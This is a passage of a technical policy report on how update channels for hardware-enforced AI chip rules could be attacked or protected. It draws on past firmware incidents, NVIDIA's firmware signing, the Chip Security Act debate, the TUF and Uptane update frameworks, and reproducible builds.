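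Viasat found no physical damage to the modems, and a factory reset could fully restore them. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March, because new modems were often the quickest way to get customers back online. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and that thousands never came back online. The attackers also flooded the network with requests to keep customers from reconnecting when they tried to restore their modems. Attackers who locked down AI chips might likewise attack the approvers' signing systems to delay the repair.

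It isn't clear whether the attackers hijacked an update channel. Viasat said in its 2022 report that it had no evidence they had used its normal update processes. The following year, its security chief said they had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send the destructive program. The later account drew on a longer investigation.

An attack in the United States did more lasting damage. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, more than 600,000 home and small-office routers belonging to one internet provider stopped working, according to The Hacker News (2024). Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, found that 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from public scans over those three days. Customers had to replace the hardware. Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) suggests that the attackers used either an unknown flaw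 or weak passwords on an exposed control page, so this probably wasn't a hijacked update either. But it shows that remote access alone is enough to permanently disable hardware.

The third case did no harm, and it certainly involved an update channel. The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) describes an abandoned copy of Popcorn Time, an app for watching pirated films. Its updater was still running on an estimated 2.5 to 3 million Windows computers and at least 250,000 Macs. It had full control of the machine and installed whatever it received without checking the sender. The Dutch firm Eye Security noticed that nobody owned one of the web addresses the updater contacted, so it registered the address and began receiving about 50 requests a second.

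After taking legal advice, Eye Security replied with an update that stopped the updater and disabled it. The firm sent more than 2 million copies between November 2025 and March 2026, and requests fell by 98%. Eye Security didn't have to break into anything, and a criminal who had registered the address first could have sent ransomware just as easily.

Disabling the updater was the right fix for an abandoned film app, but on an AI chip it could make a malicious rule permanent, because the approvers could no longer remove it. If the chip also needed operating licences, it would stop working once a licence required a newer version.

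### What would a day's lock-down cost?

A rough figure for the direct loss is the number of idle chips, multiplied by the hours they are idle and the price of an hour's use. For 100,000 chips locked for one day, at an illustrative price of 3 dollars per chip-hour, this comes to

100,000 × 24 × $3 = $7.2 million

The cost rises in proportion to the price, so at 5 dollars an hour it would be $12 million. The length of the lock-down probably matters more. If the approvers took two weeks to agree on a repair, the loss at 3 dollars an hour would be about $101 million. A malicious rule that slowed the same chips by 10% for 90 days would cost about $65 million, as much as a nine-day lock-down, and the owner might never learn why the chips were slow.

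These figures leave out much, including the effects on services that depend on the chips. The Viasat attack disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and Viasat hadn't known that a large wind farm relied on its network. Chip owners may know just as little about what their customers' customers are running.

The calculation also assumes that only the locked chips are idle. The chips in a large training run work together, so locking 160 of the 16,000 in a run like Meta's could halt all of them until engineers removed the locked ones. If a lock-down affected much of the world's supply, customers would bid up the price of the remaining chips, so the usual hourly price would understate the loss.

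Permanent damage would cost far more, because the owner would have to buy new chips and wait for them. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the world's installed NVIDIA computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year, so it doubles in roughly ten months. If an attack destroyed the whole stock, factories working at that pace would need about ten months to replace it. The owner of 100,000 ruined chips might get replacements sooner by outbidding other buyers. If the wait lasted ten months, the lost computing time alone would be worth about $2.2 billion at $3 per chip per hour.

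## Do rule updates add a danger that chip firmware updates do not already carry?

Most of these harms could occur without a rule channel. The graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres already run firmware that their makers can replace with a signed update. Petrie and Aarne cite a source that describes one small processor on NVIDIA's GPUs as having full access to everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. Malicious firmware there could presumably stop the chip, slow it, corrupt its results or leak its data. Only one of the harms, lifting the rules for one party, requires rules to exist.

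Rule updates would therefore add fairly little to what an attacker could do to a single chip, but they could let an attacker reach many more chips, and a state that succeeded could gain much more from the attack.

### How operators update GPU firmware today

NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* covers the DGX H100 and H200, servers NVIDIA builds around its own GPUs. The operator downloads new firmware from NVIDIA's support portal after logging in, then either sends it to the server's management controller, a small computer for running the server remotely, or installs it with a command from the operating system. The operator can update many servers together by listing them in one file. New GPU firmware takes effect only after the operator turns the server off and on again, and a few components also need the mains power cut.

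The operator therefore decides when to install an update, and can keep using the chips after skipping one. Customers of other server makers have similar control. For example, Dell's support article *PowerEdge* directs customers to find GPU firmware on Dell's website and install it themselves.

NVIDIA signs its firmware packages, and the chip checks signatures at every start. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, two recent generations of NVIDIA GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell, contain a security processor that starts from permanent memory as soon as the power comes on. Software on the server gives it the next piece of firmware, with a fingerprint, an RSA public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main management program. Because anyone could otherwise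 supply their own public key from outside the chip, the security processor presumably compares the key with something fixed in the hardware, as in the variant that Regenscheid describes.

This channel has weaknesses too. A large quantum computer could break RSA, and an old version with a known flaw may still be installable, since NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a section on forcing a downgrade. Rollback is more limited for customers who use NVIDIA's Secure AI features. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that going back from version 1.8.0 or later of one firmware package to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". It also warns that version 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from its server during start-up in one security mode. Faults like this are a good reason for operators to test new firmware before installing it everywhere.

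Someone who took over NVIDIA's firmware signing could make malicious code available to a large share of the world's AI chips. (The NVIDIA certificates that leaked in 2022 couldn't be used for this, because they were for Windows software.) But the code would spread only as operators chose to install it, and some would probably wait for months.

### The case that controls make chips less secure

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no evidence of a backdoor. The episode supports one of the industry's arguments, that buyers may distrust a chip because of controls that politicians have only proposed.

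NVIDIA's security chief replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he denied that the company's chips had any such features and argued that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that owners could not remove. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA's GPUs are also used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could be dangerous.

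By this standard, NVIDIA's own signing system is a single point of failure, since whoever controls it can write firmware that disables a GPU. The more important difference is consent, because a GPU owner can decline new firmware but couldn't decline a kill switch. NVIDIA does accept software features that the user controls.

NVIDIA has since partly moved away from this position. The Decoder, citing Reuters, described NVIDIA's location software as an option that customers could install. The company now plans to require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that NVIDIA had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). However, NVIDIA hasn't presented the tool as a way to stop a chip from running.

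The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, makes a more specific argument against the Chip Security Act. Manufacturers would sell chips with the same location mechanism in the United States and abroad, so an adversary who found a flaw in it might learn where the American government and military keep their chips, or use the mechanism to disable them. The Center also expects older chips to keep their flaws even after the rules for new chips improve.

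The danger that an attacker could disable chips depends on what the mechanism can do. A program that only answers location checks would give an attacker a foothold, but the attacker would need another flaw to stop the chip. The Center bases its kill-switch warning on a clause in the Senate bill that would have officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and on earlier proposals for operating licences. The warning fits those licences much better than location checks.

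Both NVIDIA and the Center cite the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor that let the American government read messages. The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could forge the data the government needed for access, and so keep the encryption without letting the government read their messages. The Center wrongly describes this as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. His work is better evidence that owners will escape a control than that outsiders will seize it. The Center also notes that only one commercial phone ever included Clipper, which does support the worry about lost sales.

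The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warns that rushed and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. It does not name a specific vulnerability, which may be reasonable when nobody has settled on a mechanism, but the omission makes the objection hard to test.

### The replies

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks need only a software update. The chip's owner would control the software, which would use the authenticated connections that GPUs already have for attestation and could not slow or stop the chip.

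The Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that would go further and make the commerce secretary ensure that the required mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. This duty would be useful but hard to fulfil, since testing can't show that no flaws remain.

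The Fund's case is fairly convincing for location software, but it doesn't apply to rule updates because it depends on the software having no power over the chip. A guarantee processor that enforces rules must be able to block the chip's work, so NVIDIA's objection fully applies to it.

FlexHEG instead proposes publishing the design and code, so that rival states and independent researchers could look for backdoors, and requiring several parties to approve each update. IFP, another American think tank, likewise argues that "building securely means building openly".

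Reviewers may miss weaknesses even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore propose that rival states design the system together and justify each choice to one another.

They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and take detailed images of some of the chips. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

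1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

These checks apply to devices as they leave the factory. An update changes the devices afterwards, so someone has to review every release with similar care.

Aarne and Petrie concede that a state that finds a flaw and then refuses to sign the repair might be able to "rapidly compromise a very large number of flexHEG devices". They think even the possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

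The state they have in mind is freeing its own chips, which it can study for as long as it likes and feed any file it chooses. An outsider would find it harder to attack other people's chips, and many flaws that help an owner can't be exploited remotely. But a flaw in the code that handles updates or licences might work against any chip that a malicious file could reach. Petrie and Aarne separately list attacks on the infrastructure that authorises the chips, including key theft, among the threats they expect.

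### Where the two channels differ

The table compares today's GPU firmware with the rule channel proposed for flexHEG. A design property is something the chip itself enforces, while an operational hope depends on people continuing to work carefully.

| Feature | GPU firmware today | Proposed rule channel | Design property or operational hope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Owner chooses when, or whether | Owner must update or stop using the chip | Design |
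| Expiry | Old firmware keeps running | All chips may share one date | Design |
| Hardware | Makers have their own firmware and keys | One standard processor on many makers' chips | Design |
| Value to states | High | Probably higher | Mostly neither |
| Code | Mostly proprietary | Small and open | Openness is design; staying small is a hope |
| Releases | About five a year for one NVIDIA server | About four a year | Hope |
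| Signers | The maker | Several approvers | The number is design; their independence is a hope |
| Delivery | Operator can carry files in by hand | Same, with one-way links as an option | Mostly hope |

### Features that make a rule channel worse

Forced installation does the most harm when the approvers sign a malicious version by mistake, as SolarWinds did. Nearly half of Orion's customers seem never to have installed an infected version, but operating licences would make such lucky escapes much less likely.

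Suppose licences last *L* days and expire on evenly spread dates, and every renewal from now on requires the malicious version. Even if all owners wait until the last moment, the share of chips running it after *t* days is

*t* / *L*

until it reaches the whole fleet. With 90-day licences, that means a third of the chips after 30 days and all of them after 90. SUNBURST went undetected for much longer.

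A common expiry date, as in Aarne and Petrie's variant without separate licences, could make a malicious version spread faster. If that version came out a week before the expiry date, the whole fleet would have to install it within the week, unless the approvers extended the old version. Licences for individual chips could have staggered dates, which would give the approvers more time to notice a problem.

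Forced updates have a security benefit, though. Some of NotPetya's methods worked only on computers that lacked a months-old patch, and GPU owners can leave known flaws unpatched for just as long. A licence that forces updates could fix such a flaw across the fleet within a few months. This partly addresses the Center's complaint about older chips, provided that someone keeps writing updates for them.

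Uniform hardware is a more straightforward disadvantage. NVIDIA makes most of the AI chips in use, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own designs, and an attacker with NVIDIA's signing key couldn't update a Google chip. FlexHEG proposes a standard guarantee processor that works with different makers' chips. A shared design would be easier to review, but a single flaw could then affect all of those chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. Like the paired processors described earlier, they wouldn't stop a malicious update that all of them installed.

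States already have good reason to attack GPU firmware, since doing so could give them access to a rival's models. A rule channel would also let them bind their rivals while escaping the rules themselves. Designers can reduce this incentive by building hardware that can only attest, but they can't do much about the rivalry. Petrie and colleagues think governments are unlikely to adopt a comprehensive system unless they come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would probably assign their best attackers to the channel.

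### Features that could make it better

A guarantee processor would be much simpler than a whole GPU system. For one recent system, NVIDIA lists ten firmware and software files, for parts ranging from network cards to power supplies. But some of the existing security code may be good. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of NVIDIA's small processors appears to be formally verified, meaning that someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

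The rule code might not stay small, either. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main computing units, so it could check samples of the GPU's results. They also suggest that a language model running locally could look for disguised workloads. Reviewers can't audit a language model line by line, as they can a short program that counts operations.

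They also suggest a classifier that recognises forbidden work from its general pattern. It would be harder to fool if its details stayed secret, but they acknowledge that secrecy wouldn't suit agreements that rely on openness. The approvers might therefore have to choose between code that everyone can inspect and rules that are hard to evade.

Reviewers would have more time for each release if there were fewer of them. If the version numbers in NVIDIA's update guide stand for years and months, as they appear to, the company released five versions for the DGX H100 and H200 between April 2025 and March 2026. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about as often, every three months. The shorter lifetimes proposed for the first versions could make releases most frequent early on, when reviewers have the least experience.

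Requiring several signatures is a clearer improvement, at least if the signers don't all rely on the same build server. But an early version might not fully protect against stolen keys. Petrie and Aarne consider turning an existing component into a guarantee processor by changing its firmware. A thief might then need only the component maker's own key to replace the code that counts the approvers' signatures.

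NVIDIA could also protect ordinary firmware by requiring a second signature from an independent reviewer or the GPU's owner, without putting any rules on its chips. Any chip maker could likewise keep its code small, release updates carefully and isolate their delivery. But designers of enforced rules would find it harder to drop forced installation than makers of ordinary firmware would.

Isolated delivery offers the least improvement over current practice. GPU operators can already download firmware on one machine and carry it to another that has no internet connection. Isolation also would not stop a malicious rule that needed no outside instructions, and a one-way link would still let the update in. An isolated data centre would be safer if its staff inspected each update before installing it, but shorter licences would leave them less time to do so.

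## How do TUF and Uptane limit the damage from stolen keys?

An update channel that has to last for years will probably have a signing key stolen at some point, however careful its owners are. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for channels that stay mostly safe when this happens. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) introduced it after two well-known Linux projects had struggled to recover from break-ins.

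In August 2008, intruders broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora then gave its users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have stolen. At about the same time, intruders got the signing system of Red Hat, another Linux supplier, to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed the key never left the special hardware that held it, but the company had no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting the malicious packages.

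Samuel and colleagues compared 16 updaters and configurations of the time. Those that signed files relied on one key's signature, and four did nothing to stop an attacker from hiding new updates. TUF is designed for an attacker who already has at least one key and can answer a device's requests for updates, for example by intercepting its connection. An attack succeeds if the device installs or keeps anything other than the newest version.

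### Five attacks and four roles

The specification from The Update Framework covers ten kinds of attack. They include the rollback and freeze attacks described earlier, in which a device goes back to an old version or never learns of a new one. Three others are important here:

- In an arbitrary software attack, the device installs a file that the attacker has chosen.
- In a mix-and-match attack, it combines files that the vendor never offered together, such as a new program and an old, flawed component.
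- In an endless data attack, a server keeps sending data until the device runs out of storage.

TUF divides the power of a single signing key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where to keep its keys | Sensible lifetime of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and the number of signatures each role needs | Offline | A year or more |
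| Targets | The length and fingerprint of each file that devices may install | Offline | About the time between releases |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Preferably offline | Slightly longer than the time between releases |
| Timestamp | The version number and fingerprint of the current snapshot file | Online | A day or two |

An offline key is kept where the update server can't reach it, such as on a separate machine or in a safe, so a person has to take part in each signing. An online key is kept on a connected server that signs automatically. TUF needs a newly signed timestamp file every day or so, which isn't practical to do by hand, so the timestamp key is usually online and is the easiest to steal. TUF therefore gives it the least power. Samuel and colleagues describe the risk from a key as the probability that it is stolen times the damage a thief could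 do with it, though they admit that neither can be measured precisely.

The targets role can delegate part of its authority. In an early trial with PyPI, the public library of code for the Python language, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 projects its own delegated role. A thief with one developer's key could then tamper only with that developer's projects. The snapshot file had to list every role, so it grew to 1.5 megabytes. Compression reduced it to 460 kilobytes, about what the existing, insecure updater downloaded on each run.

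Any role can also require signatures from several keys, as in k-of-n approval. If a thief has a chance *p* of getting each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least *k* of *n* is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. With an illustrative *p* of 5%, a role that needs three of four keys has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling to a thief, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. But thefts are often not independent. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys will probably store several of them together, where they give little more protection than one. They also recommend generating keys with different software, because a flaw in one program could weaken every key it produced.

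### Following one device through a check

Suppose the network-card maker from the start of the report distributes its firmware through TUF. One server has been in storage for six months, and the newest root file it has is number 3. Since then, the maker has replaced some keys and published root files 4 and 5. When the server comes back into use, its update software follows these steps:

1. It records the time and uses it for every expiry check that follows, so that no file can expire partway through.
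2. It downloads root file 4. It accepts the file only if enough of the keys listed in file 3 have signed it, and enough of the keys listed in file 4 as well. It does the same for file 5, finds no file 6, and checks that file 5 hasn't expired.
3. It downloads the timestamp file, stopping at a fixed size limit. It checks the signature, the expiry date, and that the version number is higher than the last one it saw. If the number is the same, nothing has changed and the check ends here.
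4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the details in the timestamp file. After checking the signatures and expiry date, it makes sure that no targets file has gone back to an earlier version or disappeared from the list.
5. It downloads the targets file, checks that its version matches the snapshot file, and again checks the signatures and expiry date.
6. It downloads version 8 of the firmware, up to the length given in the targets file, and passes it to the installer only if the fingerprint matches.

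The size limits stop endless data attacks, and the expiry dates limit freezes. The snapshot file prevents mix-and-match attacks because it fixes which targets files belong together. An attacker who controls the connection can still block every update, but can't hide this for long. Once the timestamp file expires, the software reports a possible freeze attack. (It can't do this if the attacker can also set back the server's clock.)

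The server needs every root file between its own and the newest, so the maker has to keep them all available. A device that missed several key changes can then catch up without trusting any key that the previous keys didn't approve.

### What can a thief do with each key?

The table below adapts the analysis by Samuel and colleagues. It assumes that the thief has enough keys to meet a role's threshold and can answer the device's requests. The freeze lengths are based on example lifetimes of one day for timestamp files, two weeks for snapshot files, three months for targets files and one year for root files.

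| Roles whose keys the thief has | Can install malicious software? | Longest freeze | Can mix and match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 day | No |
| Snapshot, targets, or both | No | 1 day | No |
| Timestamp | No | 2 weeks | No |
| Timestamp and targets | No | 2 weeks | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | 3 months | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | 1 year | Yes |
| Root | Yes | No limit | Yes |

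A thief who has only the targets keys can't install anything, because devices reject a targets file unless the snapshot file lists it, and reject a snapshot file unless the timestamp file lists it. But some vendors automate both the snapshot and timestamp roles, and an intruder on the server that runs them would get both keys. The targets keys would then be the only protection against malicious software. For this reason, Samuel and colleagues think the targets role, like the root role, should require several signatures, with a minimum of two out of two for a small project. They consider a single key good enough for timestamps, and usually for snapshots.

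If the maker discovers a theft, the root role signs a new root file that leaves out the stolen keys. This avoids the problem ASUS faced, where revoking a certificate could have broken thousands of legitimate files. Under TUF, the targets role signs a list of files, so the maker only has to sign the current list again with a new key. The update software also discards its stored timestamp and snapshot files when their keys change, which undoes any fast-forward attack the thief made on their version numbers.

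A thief who still controls the connection could withhold the new root file, but only until the device's current one expires. Shorter lifetimes would reduce that delay, but the root keys would then come out of storage more often, and a device that had been off for a long time would have trouble telling a genuine old root file from a replayed one. Samuel and colleagues think lifetimes of several years are reasonable for some projects, but lifetimes that long could give a thief who has stolen several keys and can intercept connections years to use them.

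If attackers steal enough root keys, the maker cannot safely replace them over the network. It would have to deliver new keys by some other route, and The Update Framework advises assuming that attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

### Uptane's two repositories

A modern car may contain more than 100 electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run parts such as the brakes and door locks. Cars of the same model can have different ECUs, so each car needs its own set of updates. The manufacturer would have to keep its signing keys online to assemble and sign each set automatically, but people signing everything by hand with offline keys couldn't keep up.

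Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, solves this with two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles. The image repository contains the software. People manage it and keep its most important keys offline, and it offers every car the same files. The director repository runs automatically with mostly online keys and selects which of those files each car should install.

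The car's primary ECU downloads files for itself and the other ECUs. To start an update, it sends the director a signed list of the software installed in the car. The director compares this list with its own records, chooses updates that are compatible with one another, and signs instructions for that car. The primary then downloads the signed files from both repositories. It accepts an update only if both repositories give the same length and fingerprint for it, a process called full verification.

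The other ECUs, called secondaries, are supposed to repeat this check. Some are too slow or have too little memory, so the standard lets them do partial verification, which means checking only the director's targets file.

### Why one repository isn't enough

An intruder who breaks into the director gets its online keys and can tell any car to install any genuine image. The intruder can't add a new image, because the image repository hasn't signed it and the primary would find no match. Uptane recommends, but doesn't require, listing a release counter and a hardware type for each image in both repositories, so that the director can't make a car install an old version or software for the wrong ECU. A manufacturer that left out the counter would be more exposed to rollback. Even if both are listed, the intruder could freeze a car's updates or choose genuine images that don't work together,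 which could be dangerous in a moving vehicle.

If the manufacturer keeps the targets keys for the image repository offline, an intruder on the repository's server can't sign a malicious image. An intruder who also stole those keys could sign one, but cars would install it only if the director selected it too.

Uptane's separate guide to best practices nevertheless treats losing the image repository's keys as much more serious than losing the director's, and warns that attackers could then tamper with images undetected. The guide doesn't explain how a tampered image would get past the director. One likely way is that the director chooses from its recorded images without human review, and so might select a malicious one in normal operation. The two repositories are therefore less independent than they seem if one automatically copies its information from the other.

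Partial verification is a plainer weakness. If an ECU checks only the signature made with the director's targets key, a thief with that key could install malicious software on it. The thief would also need to send messages on the car's internal network, since the primary checks both repositories before passing anything on. Sending such messages is realistic, because car networks generally have no built-in security and thieves have already stolen cars by injecting messages into them.

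### Time, thresholds and recovery

Expiry dates work only if the car knows the date. An attacker who sets the car's clock far ahead can block updates by making every signed file look expired, and one who sets it back can make old files look current. Uptane therefore requires a secure source of time, and the guide advises against using GPS because attackers often fake its civilian signals. A thief with a time server's key could send any date, but ECUs refuse a time earlier than one they have already accepted from that source. The thief could freeze updates but not take a car back to older software. The manufacturer can replace the time key through the root file, and ECUs then reset their clocks so that a false future date doesn't block the correct one.

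The guide suggests requiring signatures from five of eight keys for each root role, and from three of four for the image repository's targets role. It recommends one key for each of the director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use any extra keys too.

After a break-in at the director, the manufacturer could send new keys over the air to any ECU that does full verification. ECUs limited to partial verification don't process root files and have no secure way to replace a key remotely. The guide suggests that the manufacturer consider recalling all its cars to dealers, where mechanics could check them for tampering and install known good software. A car maker can do this, though it is expensive, and it would be much harder without a network of dealers.

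### Who uses them?

TUF has spread mostly through open-source software. According to The Update Framework's *News*, the Python Software Foundation publicly generated and signed its keys in October 2020, as a first practical step towards using TUF. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, did the same in June 2021, with no single organisation in charge of its root. Google's operating system Fuchsia uses a modified version of TUF for its updates, as described in Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

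Adopters don't always use the features that help TUF withstand key theft. On 9 June 2026, a repository run by the information company Thomson Reuters (2026) required only one signature for its root file and one for its targets file, both from the same person. The timestamp and snapshot files each needed one signature from an online key. Anyone who obtained that person's root key could have taken over the whole repository. The repository may not protect anything very valuable. TUF's specification allows such arrangements for flexibility, but it calls the extreme case of using one key for everything insecure.

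Uptane's use is harder to track because manufacturers build their own versions. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers were adding Uptane to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and others. This doesn't mean that all of those companies' cars use Uptane. Renault and Bosch are among the customers of commercial update services that support it.

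### What have researchers found?

Lorch and colleagues also made the most thorough attempt to find flaws in Uptane's design. They wrote a mathematical model of version 2.1, which was still the latest release in June 2026, and had software search it for attacks. They considered eight security properties, nine sets of attacker abilities and four optional features. Checking every combination separately would have taken 8 × 9 × 2⁴ = 1,152 analyses. By analysing all combinations of the optional features together, they cut this to 72, and 69 of those finished.

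The search found all five flaws that earlier researchers had reported, and six new ones. Some let an attacker stop a car from updating, and others made the car install the wrong update. The organisation behind the standard confirmed the new flaws and proposed changes to its documents. Lorch and colleagues proved that their model allowed no attack for 14 combinations of property and attacker.

These results are less damaging to Uptane than the number of flaws makes them seem. Lorch and colleagues concentrated on secondaries that do the least checking the standard permits, so their analysis is weaker evidence about ECUs that check both repositories. But manufacturers with cheap ECUs have a reason to choose the minimum, and Uptane was supposed to make that safe.

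In *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems*, Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used a model to generate attacks, then ran them against a working copy of Uptane on test hardware. The defences held against the attacks in the model, but freezes and forged messages became possible when an implementation left out certain defences, such as the expiry checks.

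Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) analysed UniSUF, a rival to Uptane, in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*. They used an automated prover to check, among other things, that an attacker who controls all communication can't read or alter an update or replay an old one. They report that UniSUF meets all its requirements, although they argued by hand that every update eventually finishes. One of them helped design UniSUF. They also assume that the car starts with a trustworthy root certificate, so the proof doesn't show what would happen if someone stole the matching private key. It therefore can't yet be compared with the work on how Uptane survives key theft.

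### Flaws in the code

Even a sound design must be implemented correctly. X41 D-Sec (2022), a German security firm, audited the part of TUF's Python version that checks updates and reported one problem of medium severity and three of low severity. An early release of the version written in the Go language had a more serious problem with its rollback checks. Cybersecurity Help, which publishes security bulletins, warned that attackers could force devices to install older software.

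More flaws were reported in 2026. The Go version of TUF didn't properly validate the number of signatures required for delegated roles, which its developers fixed in version 2.3.1 (Go Vulnerability Database, 2026). This kind of mistake is especially worrying because requiring several signatures is what makes a single stolen key useless. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Go implementation of The Update Framework (TUF)* (2026) describes another flaw that let a malformed server reply crash the update software. In May, the same publisher reported a minor flaw in how TUF software handled capital letters when deciding which files a delegated role could sign (*Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity in The Update Framework (TUF)*, 2026).

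Fixing these flaws didn't require changing TUF's division of roles. But a device can use TUF's file formats without having TUF's protections, so the vendor has to test whether the device rejects an expired file, an old version, or an update with too few signatures.

### Code that was malicious before anyone signed it

Neither TUF nor Uptane stops an update that was malicious before it was signed. A release like SolarWinds' infected versions of Orion would pass every check in both, however many signatures the vendor required. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure and treat an attacker who can get any file signed as equivalent to one who has the key. Uptane explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package, break-ins at the build system, and physical tampering with ECUs.

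Uptane's director wouldn't help either, because it confirms that an image is the one the image repository signed but doesn't check what the image does.

Both designs could still help with the clean-up. Once a vendor learned of a malicious release, it could sign a new targets file that left the release out. If the timestamp file had a short life, devices that hadn't yet installed the release would stop accepting it within days. The vendor could also send out the last clean version again. TUF's rollback checks apply to the version numbers of the signed lists, not the software, so a new list can point to an old file. With Uptane's release counter, the vendor would have to list the old image under a higher number. But a device that had already run the malicious version might no longer carry out the checks correctly, and a new list wouldn't repair it.

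## What can stop a malicious update that is properly signed?

A vendor may end up signing malicious code because someone put it into the source, altered the program during the build, or tricked or forced a signer into approving a file. Review by more than one person is the main defence against malicious source code. Rebuilding the program independently can expose an altered build, and a public log of signed updates can expose a signature that the vendor never meant to give.

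### Building the same program twice

Most software comes out slightly different each time someone compiles it. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a study of Python packages, mentions some common causes: the build may write the current time or the name of its own folder into the program, or it may process files in a different order. A reproducible build avoids these differences, so the same source and tools produce the same bytes on any machine.

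Anyone with the source can then check a release by repeating the build. Suppose the approvers of version 13 of the chip rules don't know that a program like SUNSPOT, which swapped one source file during compilation, is running on the main build server. Two of them compile the source on their own machines and compare results (the shortened fingerprints are invented):

| Builder | Fingerprint of the source | Fingerprint of the compiled firmware |
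|---|---|---|
| Main build server | 5c1e… | e07b… |
| Approver A | 5c1e… | 3fa9… |
| Approver B | 5c1e… | 3fa9… |

The source fingerprints match because the malware restores the genuine file after the build, but the compiled versions differ. The approvers would therefore withhold their signatures and compare the files to find the inserted code. If only one approver rebuilt the update, the approvers would know that something was wrong but not which machine to suspect.

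This check, like SolarWinds' three builds, would miss a malicious tool that every builder used. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, discusses the extreme case, a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself. He thinks such an attack would be extremely complex. One precaution is to build the compiler in stages from a very small program, which the developers of Guix, a version of Linux, have reduced to 357 bytes.

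To find out whether a build system has been compromised, rebuilders have to reproduce the files that users actually download. Reproducible Builds (2026), a report from the project that promotes the technique, stresses that compiling a package twice in a test system shows only that the package can be reproduced. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has a service that tries to reproduce its official packages.

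In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages would no longer move towards the next release if the service couldn't reproduce them. The same rule applies to existing packages that stop being reproducible, though the project may grant exceptions.

Some software is much harder to reproduce. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) reports that attempts often fail. Even after one rebuild matches, a later one may not. A developer recently found that Arch Linux's checking service rated the search tool grep as reproducible, but the developer's own rebuild differed. The build downloaded translations from the internet, and these can change. Chip approvers would need to fix every input in advance, including the compiler.

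Someone also has to rebuild the software and act on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility alone does not protect users, and that very few independent verifiers exist. FlexHEG would already have organisations with a strong reason to check one another's work. Its firmware should also be easier to rebuild than most software, if it stays small and its source is public.

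### Signed build records

A vendor can also publish signed records of how it made each release. In-toto, a framework for such records, makes particular people responsible for each step between the source and the finished package. A customer can then verify that each step started with what the previous step produced. For example, the source that went into the build should have the same fingerprint as the source that came out of review.

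SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for judging these records. At build level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, which signs a record of where the source came from and how the service built it. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot influence another or access the key that signs the records.

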